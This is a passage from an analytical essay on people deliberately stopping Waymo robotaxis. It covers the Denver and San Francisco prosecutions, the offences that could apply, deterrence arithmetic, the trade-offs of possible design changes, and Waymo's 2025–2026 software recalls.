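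He risked little, since the cars could not chase him and nobody inside would confront him as a driver might. Prosecutors then removed most of the legal risk. "Because there was no damage, we don't believe that a crime was committed," a spokesman for the district attorney said. The office considered it a civil matter, leaving Waymo to sue him if it could identify him.

The office has not closed the case. It is collecting evidence of possible damage and plans to work with the city attorney on "the most appropriate legal mechanism to make this behavior stop", according to *Why is a man egging Waymo taxis?* (Sarnowski, 2026). The city attorney prosecutes breaches of Denver's ordinances, so a municipal charge remains possible. Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* reported on 3 December that officials were still investigating whether the man had committed a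 crime they could prosecute.

Waymo disagrees that there was no damage, because it had to take the cars out of service and clean them. Slashdot and Tangermann put the total cleaning bill at about $2,000. That is roughly $67 for each of the 30 episodes, which may help explain why prosecutors did not treat a single egging as serious.

The calculation fits what this man did. With almost no chance of injury or punishment, even a small satisfaction was worth repeating. It fits everyone else in Denver less well, because they could have blocked a Waymo at the same low risk, yet police attribute the whole series to one person. Low risk may be necessary for this kind of campaign, but it clearly isn't sufficient, because someone must also want to do it enough.

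Nobody has established what he wanted. His car belongs to a fleet available to Lyft drivers, and Lyft competes with Waymo, so Tangermann suggests that he may resent driverless taxis. That is a reasonable guess, but the police have not publicly identified the man.

If each of 30 blockings carried a separate 2 per cent chance of a fine, he would have about a 45 per cent chance (1 − 0.98³⁰) of being fined at least once. He would still come out ahead, with benefits of 600 against expected fines of 300. But if the police, having identified him once, could use the recordings to fine him for all 30, the expected fines would be about 45 per cent of 15,000, or 6,800. Linking the episodes would deter him far more than a modest increase in the fine, provided that each episode was an offence.

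### The San Francisco charges

In August 2025, San Francisco prosecutors took a much harder line with a 45-year-old man accused of attacking Waymos on four occasions in six weeks. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Man Charged in Connection with Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (2025) lists three counts of vandalism causing more than $400 of damage, and a fourth count of vandalism causing less than $400 of damage by someone with earlier vandalism convictions. In California, vandalism can be a felony once the damage reaches $400. Prosecutors wanted to keep the man in custody until trial.

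On 4 July, the defendant allegedly dived onto a Waymo's bonnet and put a cone over its sensors. Later that month, he allegedly damaged a side mirror, tyres, a windscreen wiper and a roof sensor on two other cars. Prosecutors say that on 11 August he stamped on a Waymo's windscreen until it caved in, while a passenger was inside the car.

The San Francisco case differs from the Denver one mainly because car parts were broken. All four San Francisco counts are for vandalism, and none is for making a car stop or frightening the passenger, though a passenger might well consider those the worst part. If the man had just stood quietly in front of each car for an hour, he would have disrupted the service more, but prosecutors would have had less to charge him with.

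The case also casts doubt on deterrence. Prosecutors allege that he committed these acts while on release in other felony cases, one of which also involved damage to a Waymo. He allegedly yelled incoherently during the last attack, and someone in that state is unlikely to weigh a 2 per cent chance of a fine against the pleasure of stopping a car.

### Offences that do not require damage

A prosecutor who finds no damage may still have other offences to consider. Four general offences cover most ways of stopping a robotaxi. They apply to ordinary vehicles too, so they do not depend on laws written specifically for driverless cars.

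| Offence | Example | Clearest use | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vandalism | California Penal Code 594: maliciously damaging, destroying or defacing property | Broken windows or sensors | A cone may leave no mark |
| Tampering | California Vehicle Code 10852: wilfully damaging or tampering with a vehicle without the owner's consent | Covering a sensor | Someone standing in the road touches nothing |
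| Obstruction | Colorado Revised Statutes 18-9-107: making a street impassable, or unreasonably inconvenient or hazardous to use | Boxing in a car in a traffic lane | Other traffic may be able to get past |
| False imprisonment | Colorado Revised Statutes 18-3-303: knowingly confining or detaining someone without consent or legal authority | Holding a car still to keep its rider there | The car may be empty, or look empty |

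The Denver prosecutors' statement covers only the first of these. Colorado's obstruction law does not require damage, and a man who parks across a lane and surrounds a car with cones has arguably broken it. Second-degree criminal tampering, another Colorado offence, covers tampering with someone else's property to cause inconvenience or annoyance. Throwing eggs at a taxi could fit that offence better than vandalism. The prosecutors may have had good reasons to reject both charges, such as doubts about whether the street was really blocked, but the lack of damage is not obviously one of them.

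False imprisonment is the crime closest to what riders complain about, but it is difficult to apply because a robotaxi's passenger can usually open the door. Watson and Doug Fulop would have stepped out beside the people attacking their cars, so a prosecutor could argue that being able to open the door gave them no real way to leave. That argument is harder to make against a protester who believed the car was empty, because Colorado law requires the person to act knowingly. Safe Street Rebel once failed to see a passenger through a Waymo's dark windows, and that mistake might have been a defence.

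In some countries, creating a danger on the road is an offence even if nobody is harmed. In England and Wales, section 22A of the Road Traffic Act 1988 makes it an offence to intentionally put something on a road or interfere with a vehicle without good cause, if the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person. Trapping a robotaxi on a fast road would probably meet that test, but putting a cone on a stationary one in a quiet side street might not. Section 25 of the same Act prohibits getting onto a vehicle on the road, or tampering with its brakes or other mechanism, without good cause. Section 315b of Germany's Criminal Code covers placing obstacles in traffic, but only if this endangers a person or valuable property.

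An offence defined by danger fits the worst induced stops, in which a passenger sits in a lane of moving traffic or an ambulance is stuck behind the car. It is little help to a company whose cars are stopped for ten minutes at a time on empty streets.

### Cameras as a deterrent

Every Waymo records its surroundings, so anyone who blocks one leaves better evidence than someone who blocks an ordinary taxi. The cameras ought to raise the 2 per cent figure in the calculation, but a recording leads to punishment only if the police can identify the person, the company cooperates and the act is an offence.

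Suspects can be hard to identify. The Denver police have photographs and video of the egg-thrower and know which company owns his car, but they have not publicly named him. In January 2026, a burglar left a yoga studio in San Francisco in a Waymo, and the police still had no suspect about six months later, according to TechSpot's *A thief used a Waymo as a getaway car* (2026). A robotaxi's cameras are even less useful for identifying protesters who wear masks.

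The company also decides much of what happens to the recordings. After the attack on Watson, which the police classified only as "malicious mischief", Waymo refused to give him its video. Barmann reported that the police could not seek a warrant for it unless Waymo wanted to press charges. A passenger may want the attackers caught, while the company that owns the evidence might prefer to avoid publicity about a frightened passenger.

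The cameras in Denver seem to have worked nearly as well as anyone could expect, since Waymo used them to connect 30 episodes to one man. But better evidence won't deter people while the expected penalty is zero.

### When the motive is protest

Cameras may attract some of the people they are supposed to deter. Safe Street Rebel, which Taylor reported was campaigning against the expansion of robotaxis, filmed its own stops and published the videos. Publicity is part of what a group like this gains from a stop, and a prosecution might bring more of it.

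Suppose that stopping a car is worth 200 to a committed protester, rather than 20. If the chance of punishment is still 2 per cent, the fine would have to exceed 10,000 to deter them. If the fine stayed at 500, the chance of paying it would have to be at least 40 per cent. The protester would also find it worthwhile to block a human driver, at an expected cost of 110, so the driverless car's predictable stop matters less to them than to someone who is bored or mildly annoyed.

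People were hostile to robotaxis well before the cars carried many passengers. In Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo began testing vans in 2017, people attacked driverless vehicles nearly two dozen times in two years, according to Safe Home Alabama's *Wielding Rocks and Knives, Arizonans Attack Self-Driving Cars*. People sometimes also attack the cars during protests about other issues. Fortune (2025) reported that during demonstrations against immigration raids in Los Angeles in June 2025, people vandalised Waymos that analysts valued at $150,000 to $200,000 each. A fine for delaying a car is unlikely to deter anyone willing to destroy one in front of the police.

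The law may also treat protesters more leniently than other people who block a road. In *DPP v Ziegler* (2021), the UK Supreme Court held that protesters who deliberately obstruct a highway can have a lawful excuse if convicting them would disproportionately restrict their rights. Courts consider factors such as how long the obstruction lasts and how many people it affects. Unlike the men who wanted Amina V.'s phone number, protesters who held up an empty robotaxi for ten minutes in a quiet street could argue that they had a lawful excuse.

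## Design changes and what each one costs

The law deters only some of the people who stop robotaxis, so companies also have reason to change the cars. Most possible changes would make a car move in situations where it now stays put, and staying put is sometimes right.

| Change | Induced stops it could help with | New mistake it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Checks between sensors | False objects shown to one sensor | The car ignores a real object that only one sensor detects |
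| Cameras facing the car's own body | Cones and covers placed on the car | The car stops for dirt, or drives off with someone holding on |
| Slowing, rerouting or moving aside before a full stop | Roadside objects, partial faults, doubtful readings | The car carries on into a real hazard |
| Edging forward or backing away | People standing in front | The car hits someone its software has missed |
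| Passenger controls and alarms | Attacks on riders | A frightened or malicious rider endangers people outside |
| Faster retrieval | Stops that need a person at the car | A worker restarts the car before finding the cause |
| Police controls | Cars that block emergency crews | An impostor moves the car |

### When a stopped car should move

Suppose that something is touching a stopped car and the software has to decide whether to drive off. With invented costs, moving when someone is in danger costs 10,000, and staying put needlessly costs 10. The right decision costs nothing either way. If p is the chance that someone is in danger, moving is better when:

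10,000p < 10(1 − p)

This gives p < 10 ÷ 10,010, or just under 0.1 per cent. A car that is 99 per cent sure nobody is in danger should therefore stay where it is.

If p starts at 5 per cent, the odds of danger are 1 to 19, and they have to fall to 1 to 1,000. The car therefore needs evidence about 53 times more likely when no one is in danger than when someone is (1,000 ÷ 19). A good camera check could provide it. Suppose the check gives the all-clear in 95 per cent of safe cases and 1 per cent of dangerous ones. An all-clear is then 95 times more likely when no one is in danger, so it lowers the chance of danger to about 0.06 per cent, and the car can go.

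Someone can keep the car stopped by preventing the check from confirming that it is safe to move. If they can imitate danger, for instance with an object that the software can't distinguish from a person, the check fails every time even though nobody is at risk. Software that assumes a false alarm in only 5 per cent of safe cases would then calculate a 51 per cent chance of danger.

Allowing for tampering in the calculation would not get the car moving again. If engineers assumed that every safe car would fail the check, a failure would carry almost no information, and p would go back to about 5 per cent, which is still 50 times too high. A weak test therefore does not work against a tamperer, even when the company knows exactly what the tamperer is doing.

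The company can look for evidence that is harder to imitate, or it can make mistakes less harmful. If the car moved so slowly that the harm of hitting someone was rated at 100 instead of 10,000, the threshold for moving would rise to about 9 per cent, and a car that started at 5 per cent could go without further evidence. But even a slow car can seriously injure someone underneath it, as in the Cruise crash.

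### Checks between sensors

Comparing sensors helps only when one of them is wrong. Every sensor on the car correctly detects a cone or a person in the road, so comparing them doesn't prevent the methods people have used on the street.

Independent checks work well against a false object because their evidence multiplies. If the camera and the radar are each 8 times more likely to give an all-clear when nobody is in danger than when someone is, neither all-clear is enough alone to justify moving, but together they give a factor of 64. This multiplication works only if the sensors fail independently. Heavy rain can degrade a camera and a lidar at once, and a jacket thrown over the roof can cover both. If the second check adds no new evidence, the chance of danger stays at about 0.65 per cent and the car should not move.

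Checking sensors against each other has the best experimental support in positioning, where Nagata and colleagues detected false lidar data by comparing it with the car's measured acceleration. The evidence for obstacle detection is less encouraging, since the Tesla that stopped for a sign on a screen acted on its camera data rather than its depth sensor data. Newer lidars that vary or fingerprint their pulses register fewer false objects, though jamming can still blind some models.

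A car that brakes only when two sensors agree may fail to brake for a pedestrian whom only one detects. A compromise is to let one sensor slow the car but require two for a full stop. A false object then delays the car by a few seconds, and slowing down gives the car more time to confirm a real one.

### Cameras that inspect the car itself

Cameras pointed at the bodywork could show remote staff whether an object on the bonnet was a cone, a coat or a child.

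This would mostly shorten stops. The car still couldn't remove a cone, and a loose object might fall off in traffic. But once staff had confirmed it was only a cone, the car could drive slowly to the kerb with the cone still on it and wait there for the field team, leaving the lane free.

There appears to be no published test of such cameras against tampering. The nearest evidence, the Cruise crash, is discouraging because the software failed to recognise the woman even though a side camera had her legs in view. A better view helps only if the software, or a person who sees the footage in time, interprets it correctly.

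One false alarm per car per week would also cause about 640 extra stops a day in a fleet of 4,488 cars, the number Waymo recalled in November 2026. Some of those stops would be for wet leaves or a smear of mud. Tamperers could also cover the new cameras. If a blocked inspection camera triggers the fallback, they have another way to stop the car, but if the car keeps driving, covering the camera removes the protection it provides.

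### Slowing down or moving aside first

Under a graded fallback, a car that gets an uncertain sensor reading would first slow down, then look for another route or a place to pull over, and stop in its lane only if those failed. This would help with the needless stops that PlanFuzz found, where the car could pass between two boxes if its safety margin shrank as it slowed. It would also help a car that has lost one of several sensors. It would help little when a person is directly in front of the car.

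Two of Waymo's recalls in 2026 bear on this remedy. In May, the company recalled cars that "may slow but not stop" when they detect a potentially impassable flooded lane on faster roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) traces that recall to an incident in San Antonio on 20 April. Slowing is a milder response than stopping, but it was the wrong response to deep water.

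In June, after its cars had driven at speed into freeway construction zones, Waymo introduced software that slowed them whenever they detected that they might be in one. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) also lists better recognition of the zones and more ways for remote staff to help. Slowing gives workers more time to get clear, but the car is still in a lane where it should not be, and Waymo's cars were entering closed lanes again by October.

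If a car reroutes whenever its lane looks closed, someone can deliberately use a few cones to influence which street it takes next, as well as whether it stops. The company could limit this by restricting the car to routes already rated as safe, but a passenger might still end up on a darker street than the one they were on.

### Edging forward or backing away

A human driver often creeps forward to make a pedestrian step aside. A robotaxi can do this too, and Safe Street Rebel has complained about it. The tactic probably works on someone who is distracted or does not realise that the car is waiting.

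Edging forward should work much less well on someone who is blocking the car on purpose. It is a threat, and it moves people only if they believe the car might not stop. In the Sequential Chicken model, each side gives way because a small chance of collision always remains. A company cannot responsibly program that chance into its cars. If the car always stops short of contact, regular blockers will learn this, and edging forward will lose its effect on the people it is meant to move.

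A car that backs away doesn't threaten the person blocking it. Reversing could have helped Doug Fulop when his attacker was at the side of the car, if the road behind was clear, but it would not have helped Amina V., who had traffic behind her. If the car reversed as slowly as Waymo's remote tool moves one forward, a blocker could keep up with it at a walk. A faster car would be more likely to hit someone behind it, perhaps an accomplice who had stepped there deliberately.

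Neither Waymo nor any competitor appears to have published results on how blockers respond to either manoeuvre. Soni and Fox's experiment comes closest, but it used a very slow vehicle that never manoeuvred to get away from anyone.

### Controls and alarms for passengers

Passengers can do little during an attack except call for help. A horn or loud alarm that they could sound might attract witnesses. It is cheap and wouldn't risk hitting anyone with the car, but some attackers would ignore it, and riders could misuse it and disturb people nearby.

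A button that told the car to drive off would be far riskier. In the calculation, a passenger's report that the road is clear counts as another piece of evidence. For that report to supply the factor of 53 by itself, passengers who correctly reported a clear road in 95 per cent of safe cases could wrongly report one in no more than about 1.8 per cent of dangerous cases. A passenger whose window has just been smashed will not be that reliable, and nobody in a passenger seat can see under the wheels. The company would also have to answer for a passenger's choice to put an attacker at risk in order to escape.

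A safer control would let the passenger tell the software that an attack is happening. Remote staff could then check the cameras immediately, and the car could leave as soon as it had a clear path, without waiting to check on the rider. This would have spared Amina V. the delay after the men had left, but it would not have moved Sherman Watson's car while a man was holding the bumper.

Alarms that summon the police can send them out when there is no emergency, as cities already know. Waymo's staff have asked police to check on passengers who failed to get out, and responders have sometimes found a drunk rider asleep in the back, according to *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026), which drew on a CNN investigation. Waymo told CNN that it had cut its emergency calls about passengers by more than half. An attack button would increase those calls again if riders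 pressed it by mistake.

### Faster retrieval

A quicker field team shortens every stop that only a person at the car can end, including true fallbacks and stops caused by a cone on the bonnet or a covered sensor. The software doesn't have to make any new decisions, so this change adds less risk than the others. But it doesn't prevent any stops, and a fire engine may have been waiting for several minutes by the time the team arrives.

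The main cost of getting teams to stopped cars faster is staff. If teams are spread evenly over a city, the average distance to the nearest one falls only with the square root of the number of teams. Cutting the average drive from ten minutes to five would therefore take about four times as many teams, and cutting it to two and a half would take about sixteen times as many. Most teams would be idle on a normal day, and there would still be too few on a night when hundreds of cars stopped.

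Waymo addressed its dark-signal problem more cheaply by reducing how often its cars needed help. That does not work for a cone, because someone has to take it off the car. The car could ask passers-by to do so over a loudspeaker, but it would then have to rely on whoever replied.

San Francisco officials told CNN that police officers often have to help with stalled robotaxis. A company that saves money by keeping too few field staff nearby therefore passes part of the cost to the city.

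A worker under pressure to clear the road quickly might also restart a car without finding out why it stopped. That would do no harm if a cone was the only problem, but if the cone had also damaged a sensor, the car could drive away with the sensor still faulty.

### Letting police move a car

Police already have some ability to take over. In February 2026, an officer in Atlanta manually disengaged a Waymo that had driven into an armed standoff, and roadside staff then retrieved it, according to Rallies' *Waymo Robotaxi Stalls in Police Standoff After Recall of 2,000 Vehicles*. This brief account is weak evidence of how well takeovers usually go, but the need for them is clear enough. City leaders in Austin said Waymos obstructed the response to a mass shooting there in March.

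An officer standing beside the car can also look underneath it, which the software cannot do. A glance under the bumper could provide more than the 53-fold evidence the car needs, and by touching an object that only resembles a person to a camera, the officer can tell that it isn't one.

The car can't easily verify that the person using the control is a police officer. If anyone could use it, so could a thief or the men who wanted Amina V.'s phone number. A uniform seen on camera is weak evidence, and a single code shared by every police force would put the whole fleet at risk if it leaked. Company staff can check who is asking over the phone, but Waymo's hotline was overloaded during the San Francisco blackout. More careful checks also take longer, which can keep an ambulance waiting.

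The company could reduce the damage an impostor could do by letting an officer move the car only at walking pace and only to the nearest kerb, with the cameras recording and a remote agent able to intervene. A thief would gain little from that, but an attacker might still benefit, because a kerb in a side street could have fewer witnesses than a traffic lane.

California's new rules also let police cite the operators of driverless cars, and from July 2026 authorities could use emergency geofencing to mark areas the cars must stay out of. An order to the company's control room is easier to verify than a gesture in the street, but a forged order would do more harm because it could clear a whole district of robotaxis at once.

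### Cars that moved when they should have stayed

In one case documented by Waymo, a feature meant to keep its cars out of the way made them move when they should have stayed still. In the autumn of 2025, its cars stopped for school buses with flashing red lights, then drove on before the lights had gone off. The software has features to avoid impeding "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a new release had changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. It then sometimes classified cars that were correctly waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the cars set off.

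The mistake amounts to setting the penalty for staying put too high. If that penalty were 2,000 in the calculation instead of 10, the car would move whenever the chance of danger was below about 17 per cent. The cars received 12 citations for this behaviour and hit nobody. By 17 November 2025, Waymo had updated the fleet so that clearing the way no longer took priority over staying stopped for a school bus.

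It is unclear how well the fix worked. Austin's schools reported five more incidents that November after the update, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A year later, the US regulator opened an inquiry into the recall because most of the reported incidents had occurred after the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. However, the period after the fix was nearly a year, compared with about two months between the wide release of the faulty software and the end of the update, so most incidents could have occurred after the fix even if the rate had dropped sharply.

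The freeway faults had other documented causes. Waymo told the regulator in June 2026 that its cars had failed to recognise construction zones, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. On six occasions in April, cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing the ramps. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones closing off a lane. Waymo took its cars off the freeways, updated the software and began returning them on 25 June.

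The problem came back in the autumn, when eight more cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to the recall filing quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. Waymo changed its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to such lanes, and then three more cars drove into one. Rivers, also citing the recall documents, dates those three entries to 9 November. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reported that three cars entered a closure on Route 101 on 5 November. If these are the same three cars, the recall documents are the better evidence for the date, which matters because the entries show that the update was not enough only if they happened after it.

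At about the same time, a Waymo tried to get past a California Highway Patrol rolling roadblock, in which officers weave across all the lanes to slow the traffic behind them. Hogan points out that no written rule covers this, but that a human driver would see a police car swerving with its lights on and hang back.

California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The restriction covers both paid service and driverless testing (MyNewsLA, 2026, *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*) and will stay until Waymo corrects the problems (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo then stopped freeway driving in all five areas where it had allowed it (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo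 pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The company filed a recall over the closed lanes on 19 November. At the end of the month, its only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

Waymo filed a separate recall on the same day over junctions where a person directs traffic, and reports of the recall conflict. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Claims Journal, reports that a car followed an officer's directions, the officer was then "temporarily obstructed", and a collision followed. Waymo completed the update for this fault on 6 November. *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), a summary of the regulator's notice by the Chinese news outlet Jiemian (界面), describes cars that stop for an officer's hand signals but may not stay stopped, and limits the recall to software older than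 17 September.

The two descriptions are consistent if the car stopped for the officer, lost sight of the signal and drove on. The dates are consistent if Waymo began releasing the update on 17 September and finished on 6 November. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that put the recall at 3,871 cars instead of 4,488, but that report probably repeated the figure from the June recall.

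The hand-signal fault shows why a change aimed at pranksters could be dangerous, though no account of either November recall attributes the fault to an attempt to make the cars freeze less often. When Jason Carr hid the stop sign on his T-shirt, the Waymo drove on, so his trick did not hold it for long. If a car also drives on when a passing bus hides a police officer's raised hand, it may enter a junction full of crossing traffic. Engineers could make the car keep following an instruction after the person who gave it is out of view. That would give police better control of the junction, but it would also let a stranger hold the car for longer by briefly showing a sign.
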